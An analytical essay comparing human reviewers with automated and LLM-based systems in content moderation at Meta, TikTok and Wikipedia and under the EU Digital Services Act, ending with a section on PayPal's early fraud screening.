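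That January, Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, wrote that scanning for every kind of violation had led to "too many mistakes", according to EMARKETER's *Meta's content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals*. From then on, automated systems would look for serious violations such as terrorism and drugs, and Meta would generally deal with lesser ones only after a user reported them. Platformer's *Meta surrenders to the right on speech* reports that Meta also announced it was dropping some of its rules, including restrictions on certain criticisms of immigrants, women and transgender people, and moving moderation teams from California to Texas. A post that broke the rules in December might therefore have been allowed in February, so a drop in removals of such posts would not show whether moderation decisions had become more accurate.

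Meta estimated that in December 2024, when it was removing millions of items a day, one or two in every ten of those actions may have been mistakes. It reported a 50% reduction in mistakes in the United States for early 2025, and a reduction of more than 75% by the summer, according to its *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025). Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* (2025) reports that removals also fell. Facebook acted on 3.4 million posts for hateful content in the first quarter, the fewest since 2018, and spam removals halved from 730 million to 366 million.

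Meta would have made fewer mistakes simply by removing less, and its later figures allow a rough estimate of how much this mattered. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), about one removal in ten was wrong worldwide, compared with one or two in ten the previous December. The share of removals that were mistakes had therefore halved at best, so for the number of mistakes to fall by 75%, the number of removals must have fallen by at least half. This estimate is approximate because it compares an American count with a worldwide rate, but it suggests that much of the improvement came from removing less.

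The January change is therefore mostly evidence about thresholds. It shows that Meta's older classifiers had been acting on many posts they could not judge reliably. It provides little evidence about human review, because Meta reduced errors mainly by limiting what the software did, although it also required more layers of review in some cases.

### More capable models, fewer reviewers

By the end of 2025, Meta was testing LLMs that it thought were good enough to justify reversing its earlier changes. It said in its third-quarter report that the newest models were better than its existing "automation and human review systems" at spotting accounts that impersonated celebrities.

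In March 2026, Meta announced that it would move to such systems over the next few years, wherever they consistently outperformed its current methods, and would rely less on outside contractors. Until then it had paid people at companies such as Accenture to review posts, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026). The announcement, Meta (2026), included several early results:

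- The new systems stopped 5,000 attempts a day to steal login details that no review team had caught.
- User reports about the most impersonated celebrities fell by more than 80%.
- Views of advertisements with scams and other serious violations fell by 7%.
- The systems caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as the review teams did, with over 60% fewer mistakes.

Only the last of these directly compares AI with people on both kinds of error, and it's the most impressive. But "twice as much" may partly reflect volume, because software can examine every message and account, while a review team sees only what reaches its queue. A system could therefore catch twice as much without having better judgement than the reviewers. Volume doesn't explain the large drop in mistakes as easily, although Meta doesn't give the starting rate or describe the posts it used.

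The announcement also describes a case in which the AI had an advantage. Someone logged in to an account from a new place, changed the password and edited the profile. Each step would look harmless to a person, but together they suggested that the account had been stolen. Software can easily combine many such weak signals, which a reviewer can't do when seeing them one at a time.

By June, about half of Meta's human review requests were already going to LLMs, and the company wanted them to handle 90% for certain types of content by the end of the year, according to the Financial Times report summarised in heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026). Some staff complained that the models blocked or hid harmless posts and that the company had too few ways to measure their performance. Meta denied this, and also denied that its motive was to save money.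 The Decoder's account of the same report dates the replacement of half the requests to 2025, while others suggest 2026, so outsiders can't say exactly when the period before the change ended.

Meta was making other changes at the same time. In spring 2026 it cut about 8,000 jobs, a tenth of its workforce, and moved another 7,000 people to different work, according to The Straits Times' *Fear and anger brew inside Meta amid AI frenzy* (2026). *Meta's AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia* (2026), from APC, a network of digital rights groups, reports that the cuts included staff on the integrity teams, which work on harmful content and abuse. Meta also told employees to stop using Google's Gemini for moderation and switch to its own model, Muse Spark. If errors rose over the summer, the cause might have been less human review, a worse model, the loss of people who knew how the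 systems worked, or some combination of these.

The Next Web's *Meta planned to cut some teams by 60%* summarises a Reuters investigation from that August into a company-wide plan. In January, Mark Zuckerberg and his senior staff had proposed that AI agents do much of the daily work of thousands of employees, with many teams shrinking by as much as 60%. Meta was planning cuts based on what it expected AI to do, before AI had done it, and it abandoned the most aggressive part of the plan when the technology didn't deliver. The retreat doesn't show that the moderation models failed too, since judging a post against a written rule is a much narrower task than an employee's whole job.

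### Complaints about wrongful removals

In July 2026, Constantin reported in *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* that Meta's AI was deleting Facebook and Instagram accounts by mistake and that people who appealed often encountered more AI. This seems to conflict with Meta's assurance that people make the final decision on such appeals. Both could be true if software handles the first stages and many users never reach a person. For those users, the appeal no longer provides a human check, and a second model trained on similar data may well repeat the first one's mistake.

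In the Guardian's report of November 2026, employees described "skeleton teams" and said that the AI struggled with nuance, particularly outside English, and wrongly took down posts. Summaries of the report differ on the size of the cuts. According to bdnews24's *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026), layoffs reduced some groups by half or two-thirds. According to Dupré, some teams still have half or two-thirds of their former staff.

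The only count in these reports comes from Repro Uncensored, a group that monitors online censorship. It recorded 210 takedowns of Meta accounts in 2025 and 657 in the first six months of 2026, so the monthly rate rose from about 18 to 110. But the group can count only the cases it learns about, and people may have become more likely to report them as the issue drew attention. The figures don't show how many takedowns were mistakes, or whether a model or a person made them. Elections and other political events may also have increased both rule-breaking and enforcement.

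The staff accounts are better evidence of what went wrong than of how often it happened. One employee told the Guardian that even people who know someone at Meta now find it very hard to reach anyone who can help with a complicated case. Another tried to contact particular teams and found they no longer existed. Both accounts describe trouble correcting wrong decisions, which could do a lot of damage even if the AI were more accurate than the reviewers it replaced. If Meta made 13% fewer wrongful removals but took twice as long to reverse each one, people would spend 74% more time wrongly locked out or silenced.

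### The 13% figure

Meta replied to the Guardian that in its latest tests the new systems made 13% fewer mistakes than humans on average when enforcing its rules, and found 10% more violations. If both figures are right, both kinds of error fell, which a change of threshold alone would not normally achieve.

But the same two numbers had already appeared in the reports from June. Either the newer tests happened to give identical results, or the company was repeating the old ones.

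Neither version of the claim includes a description of the posts tested. A random sample of all posts would be almost entirely acceptable and easy to judge. A sample of the posts that used to reach reviewers would be much harder, and more relevant to whether the AI should replace those reviewers. The humans in the comparison could be the experienced reviewers Meta tests its models against before deployment, or contractors working quickly in a language they know less well.

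Another reason the employees could be right is that the 13% figure is an average. In an invented example, suppose that people were equally accurate in every language, and that the AI made 25% fewer mistakes than people on English posts, which were four-fifths of the test, but 35% more on the rest. The AI would still make 13% fewer mistakes on average. A platform that looked only at that average would replace its reviewers in every language, including those where they were better. Meta says its new systems cover the languages of 98% of people online, compared with about 80 languages before. It has not published accuracy by language, and a model can cover a language without moderating it accurately.

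The biggest omission is a hybrid of AI and human review. If reviewers get 100 posts in a thousand wrong and the AI gets 87 wrong, the AI makes 13% fewer mistakes. If 40 of those mistakes are on the same posts, reviewers would have decided the AI's other 47 correctly. A hybrid that sent even half of those 47 to reviewers, without also sending many posts that the AI would have got right, would beat the AI by more than the AI beats the reviewers. If nearly all the mistakes are on the same posts, a hybrid would gain almost nothing, and the 13% figure is compatible with either case.

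Meta's deployment rule has a related gap. The company introduces a model when it outperforms "our current methods of content enforcement", which combine older classifiers and people. This is a more demanding test than beating reviewers alone, and it's close to the decision Meta faces. But it doesn't compare the new model alone with the new model plus reviewers, which is the comparison that would justify cutting reviewers.

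### What Meta's published error rates show

Meta's regular reports provide a check on the complaints. They are independent at least in the sense that Meta committed to its precision measure before the rollout. If the AI had made enforcement much worse, precision should have dropped.

| Period | Facebook | Instagram |
|---|---:|---:|
| December 2024, rough estimate | 80–90% | 80–90% |
| July–September 2025 | more than 90% | more than 87% |
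| End of June 2026 | around 91% | around 92% |

The first row is a single estimate for all of Meta's removals, made before the company introduced its current measure. The other two rows are comparable and show no decline in precision. On Facebook, precision hardly changed while LLMs were taking over a large part of human review. On Instagram, the share of removals that were wrong fell from about 13% to 8%. Meta also says that LLMs helped cut adult nudity on Facebook from 0.10–0.11% of views in late 2025 to 0.07–0.08% by mid-2026. Graphic violence rose by 0.05 percentage points on both sites, which Meta attributes to world events.

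This is the best public evidence that Meta has replaced reviewers without losing accuracy, and it deserves more weight than the 13% because it comes from real removals that people have relabelled. But the figures stop in June, before most of the complaints the Guardian reported. Meta also defines precision in terms of individual pieces of content, while the loudest complaints are about entire accounts. It says the measure covers most, but not all, enforcement actions.

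A worldwide average can also hide a serious local failure. If a language accounts for 5% of removals and precision there falls from 90% to 70%, global precision falls by only one point. The share of removals made in error in that language would triple, from 10% to 30%, while the platform would report that precision was "around" the same as before.

In late 2025, a bug more than doubled the number of false positives at Meta for what the company calls a very brief period. A software fault affects every post the software handles until somebody notices, whereas one reviewer's bad day affects a few hundred. Averages understate this danger of automation. Having people check some decisions as they are made is one way to catch a fault sooner, even if they are normally no more accurate than the software.

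TikTok has also been replacing moderators with software, but its main figure is even less informative. When it put several hundred moderation and safety jobs in Britain at risk in August 2025, the company said that automation already accounted for more than 85% of its removals of rule-breaking posts. A company can raise that share by letting software act on more posts, whether or not the decisions are correct.

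### A cleaner comparison on Wikipedia

In all these cases, the posts and the rules may have changed between the "before" and "after" periods. TeBlunthuis, Hill and Halfaker (2021), in *Effects of Algorithmic Flagging on Fairness*, avoided this problem by comparing Wikipedia edits made in the same period under the same rules. Volunteers patrol recent edits and can undo ("revert") those that damage an article. A model scores each edit by how likely it is to be damaging, and volunteers see a flag on edits that score above certain thresholds.

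Edits that score just above a threshold are almost as likely to be damaging as those just below it, but only those above it are flagged. Any sudden jump in reverts at the threshold must therefore be due to the flag, not the quality of the edits. This method, called regression discontinuity, is similar to assigning flags at random to edits near the threshold.

There was such a jump. Volunteers reverted flagged edits more often, especially those by established editors, whose work they would otherwise have tended to trust. Other volunteers were also less likely to undo these reverts. This suggests that the flags drew attention to damage that volunteers had been overlooking, because more of the reverts should have been undone if the flags had mainly led people to revert good edits. The evidence isn't conclusive, since a flag might also discourage people from defending an edit.

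This is evidence of augmentation only near the thresholds, where the model's classifications are by definition uncertain. It doesn't show what would happen if the model reverted edits by itself. A platform that already uses thresholds, as Meta and YouTube do, has the data to run the same comparison on its own reviewers without changing anything users see. It would need only to have specialists judge which decisions were right for posts scoring just above and just below the threshold for human review.

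## Published error rates and documented failures

Meta publishes its precision figures voluntarily, but the European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) makes some disclosure mandatory. Online platforms in the EU must explain their moderation decisions to the people affected, let those people complain, and report on the results. Platforms with at least 45 million EU users must also report how accurate their automated systems are in each of the EU's 24 official languages.

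### What platforms have to publish

When a platform removes a post or closes an account in the EU, it must give the user a statement of reasons, disclosing whether it used automation. A copy goes into a public database. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, counted 630 million statements from the eight largest social media platforms for the second half of 2025.

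The largest platforms must also publish a summary every six months. These summaries used to differ in format and categories. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) introduced a common template, in which platforms report how many decisions software made alone, how accurate its removals were, how many people complained and how many complaints succeeded. Platforms had to publish their first reports in this format by the end of February 2026, according to the European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity on content moderation* (2026).

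The template does not require platforms to report how often their reviewers are wrong. A platform can therefore comply fully without showing whether its software makes fewer mistakes than its reviewers, or whether the two do better together. A test of synergy needs error rates for the software alone, the reviewers alone, and the two combined, and EU regulators have in effect asked for only one of these.

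### How much of the work is automated

TikTok removed about 104 million uploads in the EU in the first half of 2026, 94.1% of them without human review, according to Social Media Today. It had 3,738 moderators for the region, down from 6,354 in October 2024. On Facebook, software made 19.3 million (81%) of the 23.8 million removals of ordinary posts in the EU in the first half of 2025, according to Meta's *Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025).

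Even this basic figure differs between records. Trujillo and colleagues found that Facebook and Instagram reported extensive automation in their summaries but marked no statements in the database as fully automated. X marked nearly all its statements as involving no automation, which the researchers consider implausible because X had acted on almost all the posts concerned the day they appeared. YouTube reported taking 30 million actions against users' posts on its own initiative, but the database contains only about 170,000 of them.

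### Error rates that can't be compared

The accuracy figures look more precise than the automation figures but are harder to interpret. The table shows the platforms' own overall figures for the second half of 2025, which Trujillo and colleagues collected. The last column is calculated from the other three.

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share of violations among the items tested |
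|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Facebook | 100.0% | 96.0% | 52.0% | under 0.01% |
| YouTube, users' posts | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% | 1.1% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% | 75% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% | 96% |
| Snapchat | 84.0% | 94.0% | 95.0% | impossible |

The calculation works because accuracy, precision and recall are linked. If a share $\theta$ of the tested items break a rule, software with recall $r$ misses $(1-r)\theta$ of all items. With precision $p$, it also wrongly flags $r\theta(1-p)/p$ of them. Those are the only two ways to be wrong, so

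$$1 - \text{accuracy} = \theta\left[(1-r) + \frac{r(1-p)}{p}\right],$$

and the only unknown is $\theta$.

For Facebook, $\theta$ comes out at less than one violation in 10,000 items, so Meta seems to have calculated accuracy over nearly everything people post. For TikTok it comes out at 96%, so TikTok seems to have used items it had already removed. TikTok's lower accuracy therefore doesn't mean that its software is worse than Facebook's. Snapchat's three figures can't all come from the same set of posts, because its precision and recall would put its accuracy at about 89% or higher. Snapchat may have averaged the results of several systems, or measured each figure on different posts.

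TikTok's 93.8% recall is also suspicious because it exactly matches the share of TikTok's removals that were automated in the same period, which Social Media Today reported separately. The most likely explanation is that TikTok divided automated removals by all removals. If so, the figure isn't true recall, because it leaves out scams and other violations that both the software and the moderators missed.

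YouTube's recall of 0.15% is so low that it probably also measures something other than recall, especially as YouTube reports nearly perfect recall for advertisements. Facebook's 52% is the most believable recall figure in the table. If it is accurate, the software misses almost half of violations, although reviewers and users may catch some of them.

Changes over time are also hard to interpret. TikTok (2025) reported that its moderation was 99.2% accurate in the first half of 2025, before the template applied. Its precision in the following half-year was 97.6%. If the two figures measured the same thing, mistakes per removal would have tripled, but TikTok may have changed its method to fit the template.

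Facebook's 96% for automated decisions in the EU is also hard to reconcile with Meta's worldwide figure of just over 90% for nearly all enforcement in the third quarter of 2025. A difference in measurement is a much safer explanation than poor human review, because the two figures cover different regions and different sets of decisions. If they described the same removals, and software made four-fifths of them, only about two-thirds of the removals that involved people would have been correct, which would be a remarkable finding. Meta could settle the matter by publishing precision separately for automated and human decisions.

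### Must a person read every complaint?

Article 20 of the DSA lets users complain about almost any moderation decision, including a decision to leave a reported post up. Qualified staff must supervise decisions on these complaints, and platforms may not make them "solely on the basis of automated means". Many people would read this as requiring a person to look at each complaint.

In Verfassungsblog's *A Systemic Approach to Implementing the DSA’s Human-in-the-Loop Requirement* (2024), Rachel Griffin and Erik Stallman argue that the law does not require human review of every complaint. They point out that it speaks of supervision, and that its preamble makes complaint-handling systems subject to human review, not individual complaints. They also think this reading leads to better moderation. They expect overworked reviewers who glance at every case to mostly approve what the software decided,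 so they think platforms should instead have a smaller group of well-trained experts study representative samples and correct the systems that produced the errors. They make an exception for people who lose their whole account, who they think should generally be able to reach a human.

Part of their case is practical, and they quote the legal scholar Evelyn Douek, who argues that appeals alone would overload "anything but an impractically large workforce". Facebook's numbers make this doubtful, at least in the EU. In the first half of 2025, Meta received about 2.3 million complaints about removed posts, 3.8 million about closed accounts and 1.9 million from people who had reported a post that Facebook left up. At one minute each, these eight million complaints would take 133,000 hours to review, or roughly six months' work for 170 full-time reviewers. Meta already has people review every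 formal notice of illegal content, apart from duplicates, and it received more than 650,000 such notices on Facebook in the same period.

The stronger objection is that a minute is too short. Laboratory experiments on overreliance give some reason to think one-minute reviews would achieve little, but spending ten minutes on each complaint would require about 1,700 people. Meta's median time to decide a complaint on Facebook and Instagram was 0.9 hours, which includes any waiting time and doesn't show whether a person was involved.

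In October 2025 the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta's Facebook and Instagram do not let users challenge moderation decisions effectively, according to EU Reporter's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations* (2025).

### Why a reversal rate is not an error rate

Over the DSA's first two years, platforms reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users appealed internally, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). This percentage covers only appealed decisions, so it is not an error rate for all the decisions platforms made.

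An invented example shows why that doesn't follow. A platform removes 10,000 posts, 1,000 of them by mistake, so its true error rate is 10%. Of the people whose posts were removed by mistake, 30% appeal. Appeal reviewers are right 90% of the time. The two columns differ only in the share of actual rule-breakers who appeal, which is 3% in the first and 20% in the second.

| | Few rule-breakers appeal | Many rule-breakers appeal |
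|---|---:|---:|
| Wrongful removals | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Appeals from people wronged | 300 | 300 |
| Appeals from rule-breakers | 270 | 1,800 |
| Decisions reversed | 297 | 450 |
| Reversal rate | 52% | 21% |
| Reversals as a share of removals | 3.0% | 4.5% |

The platform makes the same number of mistakes in both columns, but its reversal rate falls from 52% to 21%. Dividing reversals by all removals gives 3% or 4.5%, both far below the true 10%, because most users whose content was wrongly removed never appeal. If the platform sent appeals back to the classifier that made the original decisions, and it gave the same answers, the reversal rate would be zero and the platform would appear to make no mistakes, but only because it had stopped checking for them. If it had also left 2,000 violations online, they would not appear in either column.

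Facebook's real figures vary in the same way. These figures, calculated from Meta's counts, cover ordinary posts in the EU in the first half of 2025. The shares are approximate because some complaints concern removals from earlier periods.

| Reason for removal | Automated removals | Complaints as a share of removals | Complaints that succeeded | Restored after complaint, as a share of removals |
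|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Violence and incitement | 11% | 18% | 16% | 2.8% |
| Bullying and harassment | 15% | 23% | 17% | 4.0% |
| Hateful conduct | 49% | 21% | 12% | 2.5% |
| Fraud and deception | 54% | 24% | 54% | 12.8% |
| Cybersecurity | 91% | 3% | 94% | 2.5% |
| Adult nudity and sexual activity | 94% | 14% | 55% | 7.6% |
| Spam | 99% | 4% | 27% | 1.0% |
| All reasons | 81% | 9% | 35% | 3.3% |

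Cybersecurity removals have by far the highest reversal rate on appeal, but very few are appealed. Facebook restored a smaller share of all cybersecurity removals than of all bullying removals, which have one of the lowest reversal rates on appeal.

Complaints succeed least often under the three rules where people make half or more of the removals. This may be because reviewers are more accurate than software, but these rules also leave the most room for judgement. Someone reconsidering whether a remark was bullying can nearly always find a reason to agree with the first reviewer, whereas the mistaken removal of a nude statue is easy to recognise. A fairer comparison would look at a single rule and separate complaints about automated removals from complaints about human ones. The template asks platforms for counts by rule and by removal method, but not for the two combined.

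Meta also publishes an "automation overturn rate", the share of automated actions that it later reversed for any reason. The rate was 4.1% for Facebook and Instagram combined. Meta calls this only an approximate guide to accuracy, because the company sometimes restores posts it had removed correctly and does not reverse every mistake.

For automated removals of ordinary Facebook posts, the reversal rate ranged from 5.9% in Slovenian to 24.7% in Maltese, with English at 10.7%, German at 18.5% and Italian at 23.1%. All 24 languages are above the overall rate of 4.1%, so the overall rate must include many other actions that Meta rarely reversed, and it understates how often automated removals of written posts are overturned. The cause of the differences between languages is unclear. The software may make four times as many mistakes in Italian as in Slovenian, Italians may complain more, or Meta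 may have fewer reviewers who can spot a mistake in Slovenian.

The complaints data include some missed violations, because people who report a post can complain if Facebook leaves it up. They did so 1.9 million times for ordinary posts, and Facebook then removed about 190,000 of the posts, or 10%. The data cover only violations that somebody noticed, reported and pursued after a first refusal, so they are a poor way to find private scams or violating posts in groups whose members approve of them.

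Outside bodies overturn platforms' decisions more often than the platforms do themselves. The DSA lets users take a dispute to a certified independent body, and in the first half of 2025 these bodies overturned the platform's decision in 52% of closed cases, according to the European Commission. One of them, Appeals Centre Europe, accepts disputes about posts left up as well as posts taken down on Facebook, Instagram, Pinterest, Threads, TikTok and YouTube (*Transparency Report*, 2026). Davies (2026) reports that it received more than 24,000 disputes in the year to March 2026, and that in 70% of some 1,400 hate speech cases it found that a platform had failed to enforce its own policy.

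Independence may explain part of the difference, since these bodies have less reason than a platform to defend the original decision. But people who take a dispute this far have probably lost at least once and still think they are right, so their cases are likely to be stronger than average. The 70% is good evidence that platforms leave up hate speech even after users have complained, but it doesn't measure what share of hate speech they miss.

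### When the reviewer agrees with the classifier

Individual cases show where the review process broke down, which error rates do not. One well-documented case proves that a failure can happen. Such cases can't be used to estimate how often it happens, because journalists choose striking stories and the Oversight Board, which takes only a tiny share of the appeals it receives, chooses cases that raise wider questions.

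In February 2021, a father in San Francisco photographed his toddler's swollen genitals because a nurse had asked for pictures before a video appointment. His phone copied them to Google's servers, where software flagged them as child sexual abuse. According to a 2022 New York Times report, a Google reviewer would have checked the images before the company acted. Google closed his account, which held his email, contacts and years of family photos, and reported him to the authorities. A father in Houston had a similar experience.

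Both men's cases got the human review that critics of automation usually ask for, but it only added confidence in a wrong answer because the reviewer had little more information than the software. Google told the newspaper that its reviewers had seen no rash or redness in the San Francisco pictures. Those pictures were innocent because a nurse had requested them, but the pictures themselves didn't show that.

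A San Francisco police investigator, who had obtained the contents of the father's account with a warrant and knew why the pictures existed, correctly concluded that no crime had taken place. Google still refused to restore the account, even though the investigator had far more information than the person who made the first decision.

### Reports that nobody checked

A person had at least reviewed the San Francisco report. American companies must report apparent child sexual abuse material to a national clearing house, which passes reports on to police, and automatic matching allows companies to report a file that no employee has opened. Meta says Facebook, Instagram and Threads sent more than 2.6 million reports in the last quarter of 2025, over two million of them about shared or re-shared photos and videos. That total does not separate the reports that a person had checked from those that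 nobody had.

In the United States, human review of a match also matters legally. In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), a federal appeals court ruled that police should have obtained a warrant before opening four images that Google had reported after an automatic match, because no Google employee had looked at those files. Other appeals courts have ruled differently on similar searches. Where the Wilson rule applies, a company that skips human review saves a few seconds, but an investigator must then apply for a warrant, possibly while a child is in danger.

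A reviewer who always agreed with the software could still be useful, because human review changes what the police may do with a report. Measures of accuracy would not show this benefit, since the review doesn't affect whether the report is correct.

### When no reviewer looks, or the reviewer can't act

In October 2020, Instagram's software removed a Brazilian user's post about the symptoms of breast cancer because some of its photographs showed women's nipples. The rules explicitly allowed such images for raising awareness of breast cancer. Facebook, which owns Instagram, restored the post only after the Oversight Board took up the case, and admitted that the automated removal was a mistake. Almost any reviewer who read the post would have understood its purpose. Unlike in the Google case, the necessary context was available, but no person read the post before it was removed.

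The same gap can leave a violation online. Columbia Global Freedom of Expression's *Explicit AI Images of Female Public Figures* (2024) describes an AI-generated sexual image on Instagram that resembled an Indian public figure. A user reported it as pornography, but the system automatically closed the report after 48 hours without a review. It also closed the user's appeal automatically. Meta reconsidered only after the Oversight Board selected the case, then removed the image and disabled the account that posted it.

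Here the classifier may not have made any decision about the image, and the user's report expired in the queue. The case might not appear in a table of error rates, because nobody judged the post acceptable. If a platform let a complaint expire this way in the EU, it would be hard to defend even on Griffin and Stallman's relaxed reading of Article 20, since supervising a system that discards complaints unread is a weak safeguard.

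A newer decision concerns reviewers who see a post but lack the authority to act on it. In June 2025 the Board ruled on a manipulated video in which the retired footballer Ronaldo Nazário seemed to promote an online game. It found that Meta allowed only specialist teams, not its ordinary reviewers, to enforce the ban on impersonating famous people to defraud others. Adding more ordinary reviewers under the same instructions would therefore not have helped. Meta's restriction was understandable, because celebrities do endorse products and a reviewer may not know which endorsements are genuine. But the Board thought Meta was probably leaving up a lot of scams to avoid removing a few real advertisements.

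Moderation errors may turn out to be a bigger problem for accounts than for posts. According to Meta, the Board has also agreed, for the first time, to examine how the company disables accounts. Facebook closed 108.7 million accounts in the EU in the first half of 2025, 97% of them automatically. Most of the closures were for "account integrity", which covers fake accounts. Facebook restored about 860,000 accounts after complaints, or 0.8% of the total. That is still a large number of people and businesses to have locked out, and it excludes anyone who gave up trying to get an account back.

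### One mistake, repeated automatically

Meta keeps banks of images that reviewers have judged to break its rules, and software removes any copy it finds, including copies of images the reviewers misjudged.

A reviewer mistakenly added a cartoon of Colombian police officers beating someone to one of these banks. The cartoon was political criticism and broke no rule, but the software then removed it wherever it appeared, in what the Oversight Board called a "mass and disproportionate removal". 215 affected users appealed, and 98% of them won, but Meta still kept the cartoon in the bank until the case reached the Board.

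The software correctly matched each image it removed to one in the bank, and about 210 of the 215 appeals succeeded. The failure was that each successful appeal restored one post without removing the cartoon from the bank, so the next person to share it had to go through the same process. This strongly supports Griffin and Stallman's argument that correcting a system matters more than correcting individual decisions. It also shows why they shouldn't want too few individual appeals, because without those 215, nothing would have suggested that the bank contained an error.

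It also suggests a better use for reversal rates. A rate of 98% for a single image almost certainly means that something is wrong with that entry. According to Meta's *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon*, the company told the Board it was testing a "hygiene sweep" that would use appeals to find the causes of false positives. By 2025, Meta said it re-examined an entry in its banks whenever the volume of removals or the success of appeals looked abnormal. Facebook's 94% reversal rate for cybersecurity removals, in the table above, seems high enough to warrant such a check. It covers about 41,000 complaints, and a faulty rule or a bad list of links could produce it.

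### Reviewers who were right

The appeals over the Colombian cartoon are also among the clearest recorded examples of review correcting a consequential automated error. Such examples are scarce, probably more because successful reviews are rarely recorded than because reviewers rarely correct errors. When a reviewer rejects a false flag, the post stays up and its author never learns about the flag. Hardly any of the flagged videos that YouTube's reviewers cleared before the pandemic made the news. Published cases therefore make human review look worse than it is.

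A reviewer's correct decision can also be reversed. London police feared that a drill music video referring to a 2017 shooting could lead to retaliation between gangs, and Instagram removed it at their request. Staff took down 52 posts containing the track and automated systems removed it another 112 times, according to Androbreak's *Meta's Oversight Board told Instagram to reinstate drill music video*. The musician appealed, and a reviewer outside the specialist team that had handled the police request restored the video. About a week later, Instagram removed it again after another police request. The Board decided that the removal was a mistake and questioned whether Meta had made its own assessment of what the police told it.

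A person made the original error, and the software only repeated it. An ordinary reviewer, without the police's account of the danger, reached the decision that the Board later endorsed. This may have been luck, or the reviewer may have judged the video by the rules rather than by who had asked for its removal. Instagram's procedure gave the specialist team's decision priority over the appeal, so the reviewer's decision could not stand.

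## Fraud screening: payments, online shops and public benefits

When the Oversight Board overrules Instagram, one group of people has disagreed with another. Fraud screening decisions can often be checked more reliably, because the holder of a stolen card usually notices the payment and asks the bank for the money back. The bank then reverses the payment, which is called a chargeback. This also happens fairly soon. PayPal said in its annual report to US regulators, *Form 10-K* (2002), that it typically records a loss within 90 days of the payment.

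Chargebacks are still an imperfect check on fraud decisions, because many have nothing to do with stolen cards. PayPal (2002), a prospectus, attributes $6.9 million of the chargebacks on 2001 payments to unauthorised card use and $16.9 million to disputes with merchants, for instance over whether goods had arrived or matched their description. Deciding who is right in such a dispute can be as much a matter of judgement as deciding whether a joke is bullying. Some cardholders also dispute purchases they really made.

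The bigger problem is that blocked payments produce no chargebacks, so companies learn a lot about the fraud they miss but very little about the legitimate payments they block. This is roughly the reverse of content moderation.

A company can estimate how many honest customers it blocks by accepting a small random sample of the payments it would normally reject. Suppose it would normally block 10,000 payments a month and accepts 200 of them at random. If 120 of the 200 lead to chargebacks, about 60% of the blocks are correct and the company is turning away around 4,000 honest customers a month. With a sample of 200, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 3,300 to 4,700. At $50 a payment, the 120 frauds would cost $6,000, a modest price for an estimate the company can't get any other way.

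### PayPal before Igor

PayPal is the best-known case of people and software fighting fraud together. It launched in October 1999, but chargebacks were slow to arrive. Max Levchin, its co-founder and chief technology officer, recalled in Stanford eCorner's *Coping with Fraud* (2004) that none came for six months, so he and co-founder Peter Thiel decided that people were fundamentally good. PayPal set aside $13,000 for losses on $46 million of payments in the first quarter of 2000, and $5.1 million on $423 million two quarters later.

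In one episode between July and October 2000, thieves using stolen card numbers cost the company $5.7 million, or 64% of that year's chargebacks for unauthorised payments. MasterCard later fined the company $313,600 for excessive chargebacks.

Thiel describes the company's response in his book *Zero to One* (2014). There were too many payments to check by hand, so Levchin's team studied the frauds and wrote software to cancel suspicious payments automatically. Within an hour or two, the thieves noticed and changed their methods. The new methods fooled the software but were less likely to fool PayPal's analysts. Levchin's engineers then rewrote the program so that it flagged the most suspicious payments and left the decision to a person. They called it Igor, after a Russian fraudster who had taunted them.

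The account is plausible, but it is a founder's story and gives no error rates for the people or the software alone. It also makes full human review sound less feasible than it was, because the obstacle was cost. PayPal handled 9.4 million payments in the third quarter of 2000, or about 70 a minute. At a minute each, checking them all would have taken about 300 full-time staff working in shifts, a ruinous expense for a start-up with revenue of $2.3 million that quarter. By the end of 2001, though, the company had more than 400 people in customer support.

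Igor looked for patterns linking accounts and payments, to limit the loss once stolen money was inside PayPal. A second program, ILYA, used the characteristics of accounts and payments to stop stolen money from entering or leaving. In moderation terms, Igor did triage. Unlike in the trials at Google, the people it was trying to catch were studying its decisions, so a pattern could stop working within hours. A person who can recognise a new trick without thousands of labelled examples is most useful in this situation.

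### What happened to the losses

PayPal's founders' recollections of its fraud losses differ from one another and from the company's accounts. Levchin said in a talk that PayPal was losing about $12 million a month to fraud in June 2000, while *PayPal*, a podcast from Sequoia Capital, one of its investors, gives $10 million. PayPal's provision for losses was $2.6 million for that entire quarter and $11 million for the year. In the same talk, Levchin put the loss rate at the end of 2001 first at 0.55% of payments and then at 0.37%. Plaid's *PayPal's history of fighting fraud* gives a figure of $2,300 an hour, taken from a book by a former PayPal executive. That is $5.1 million a quarter, which matches the provision for the third quarter of 2000.

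The table therefore uses the filings. The loss rates for 2001 come from dividing each quarter's provision by its payments.

| Quarter | Payments | Provision for losses | Loss rate | Share of payments funded by card |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| April–June 2000 | $249 million | $2.6 million | 1.04% | 81% |
| July–September 2000 | $423 million | $5.1 million | 1.21% | 74% |
| October–December 2000 | $544 million | $3.3 million | 0.61% | 57% |
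| January–March 2001 | $643 million | $3.1 million | 0.48% | 49% |
| April–June 2001 | $747 million | $2.4 million | 0.33% | 51% |
| July–September 2001 | $925 million | $4.2 million | 0.45% | 53% |
| October–December 2001 | $1,206 million | $5.1 million | 0.42% | 52% |

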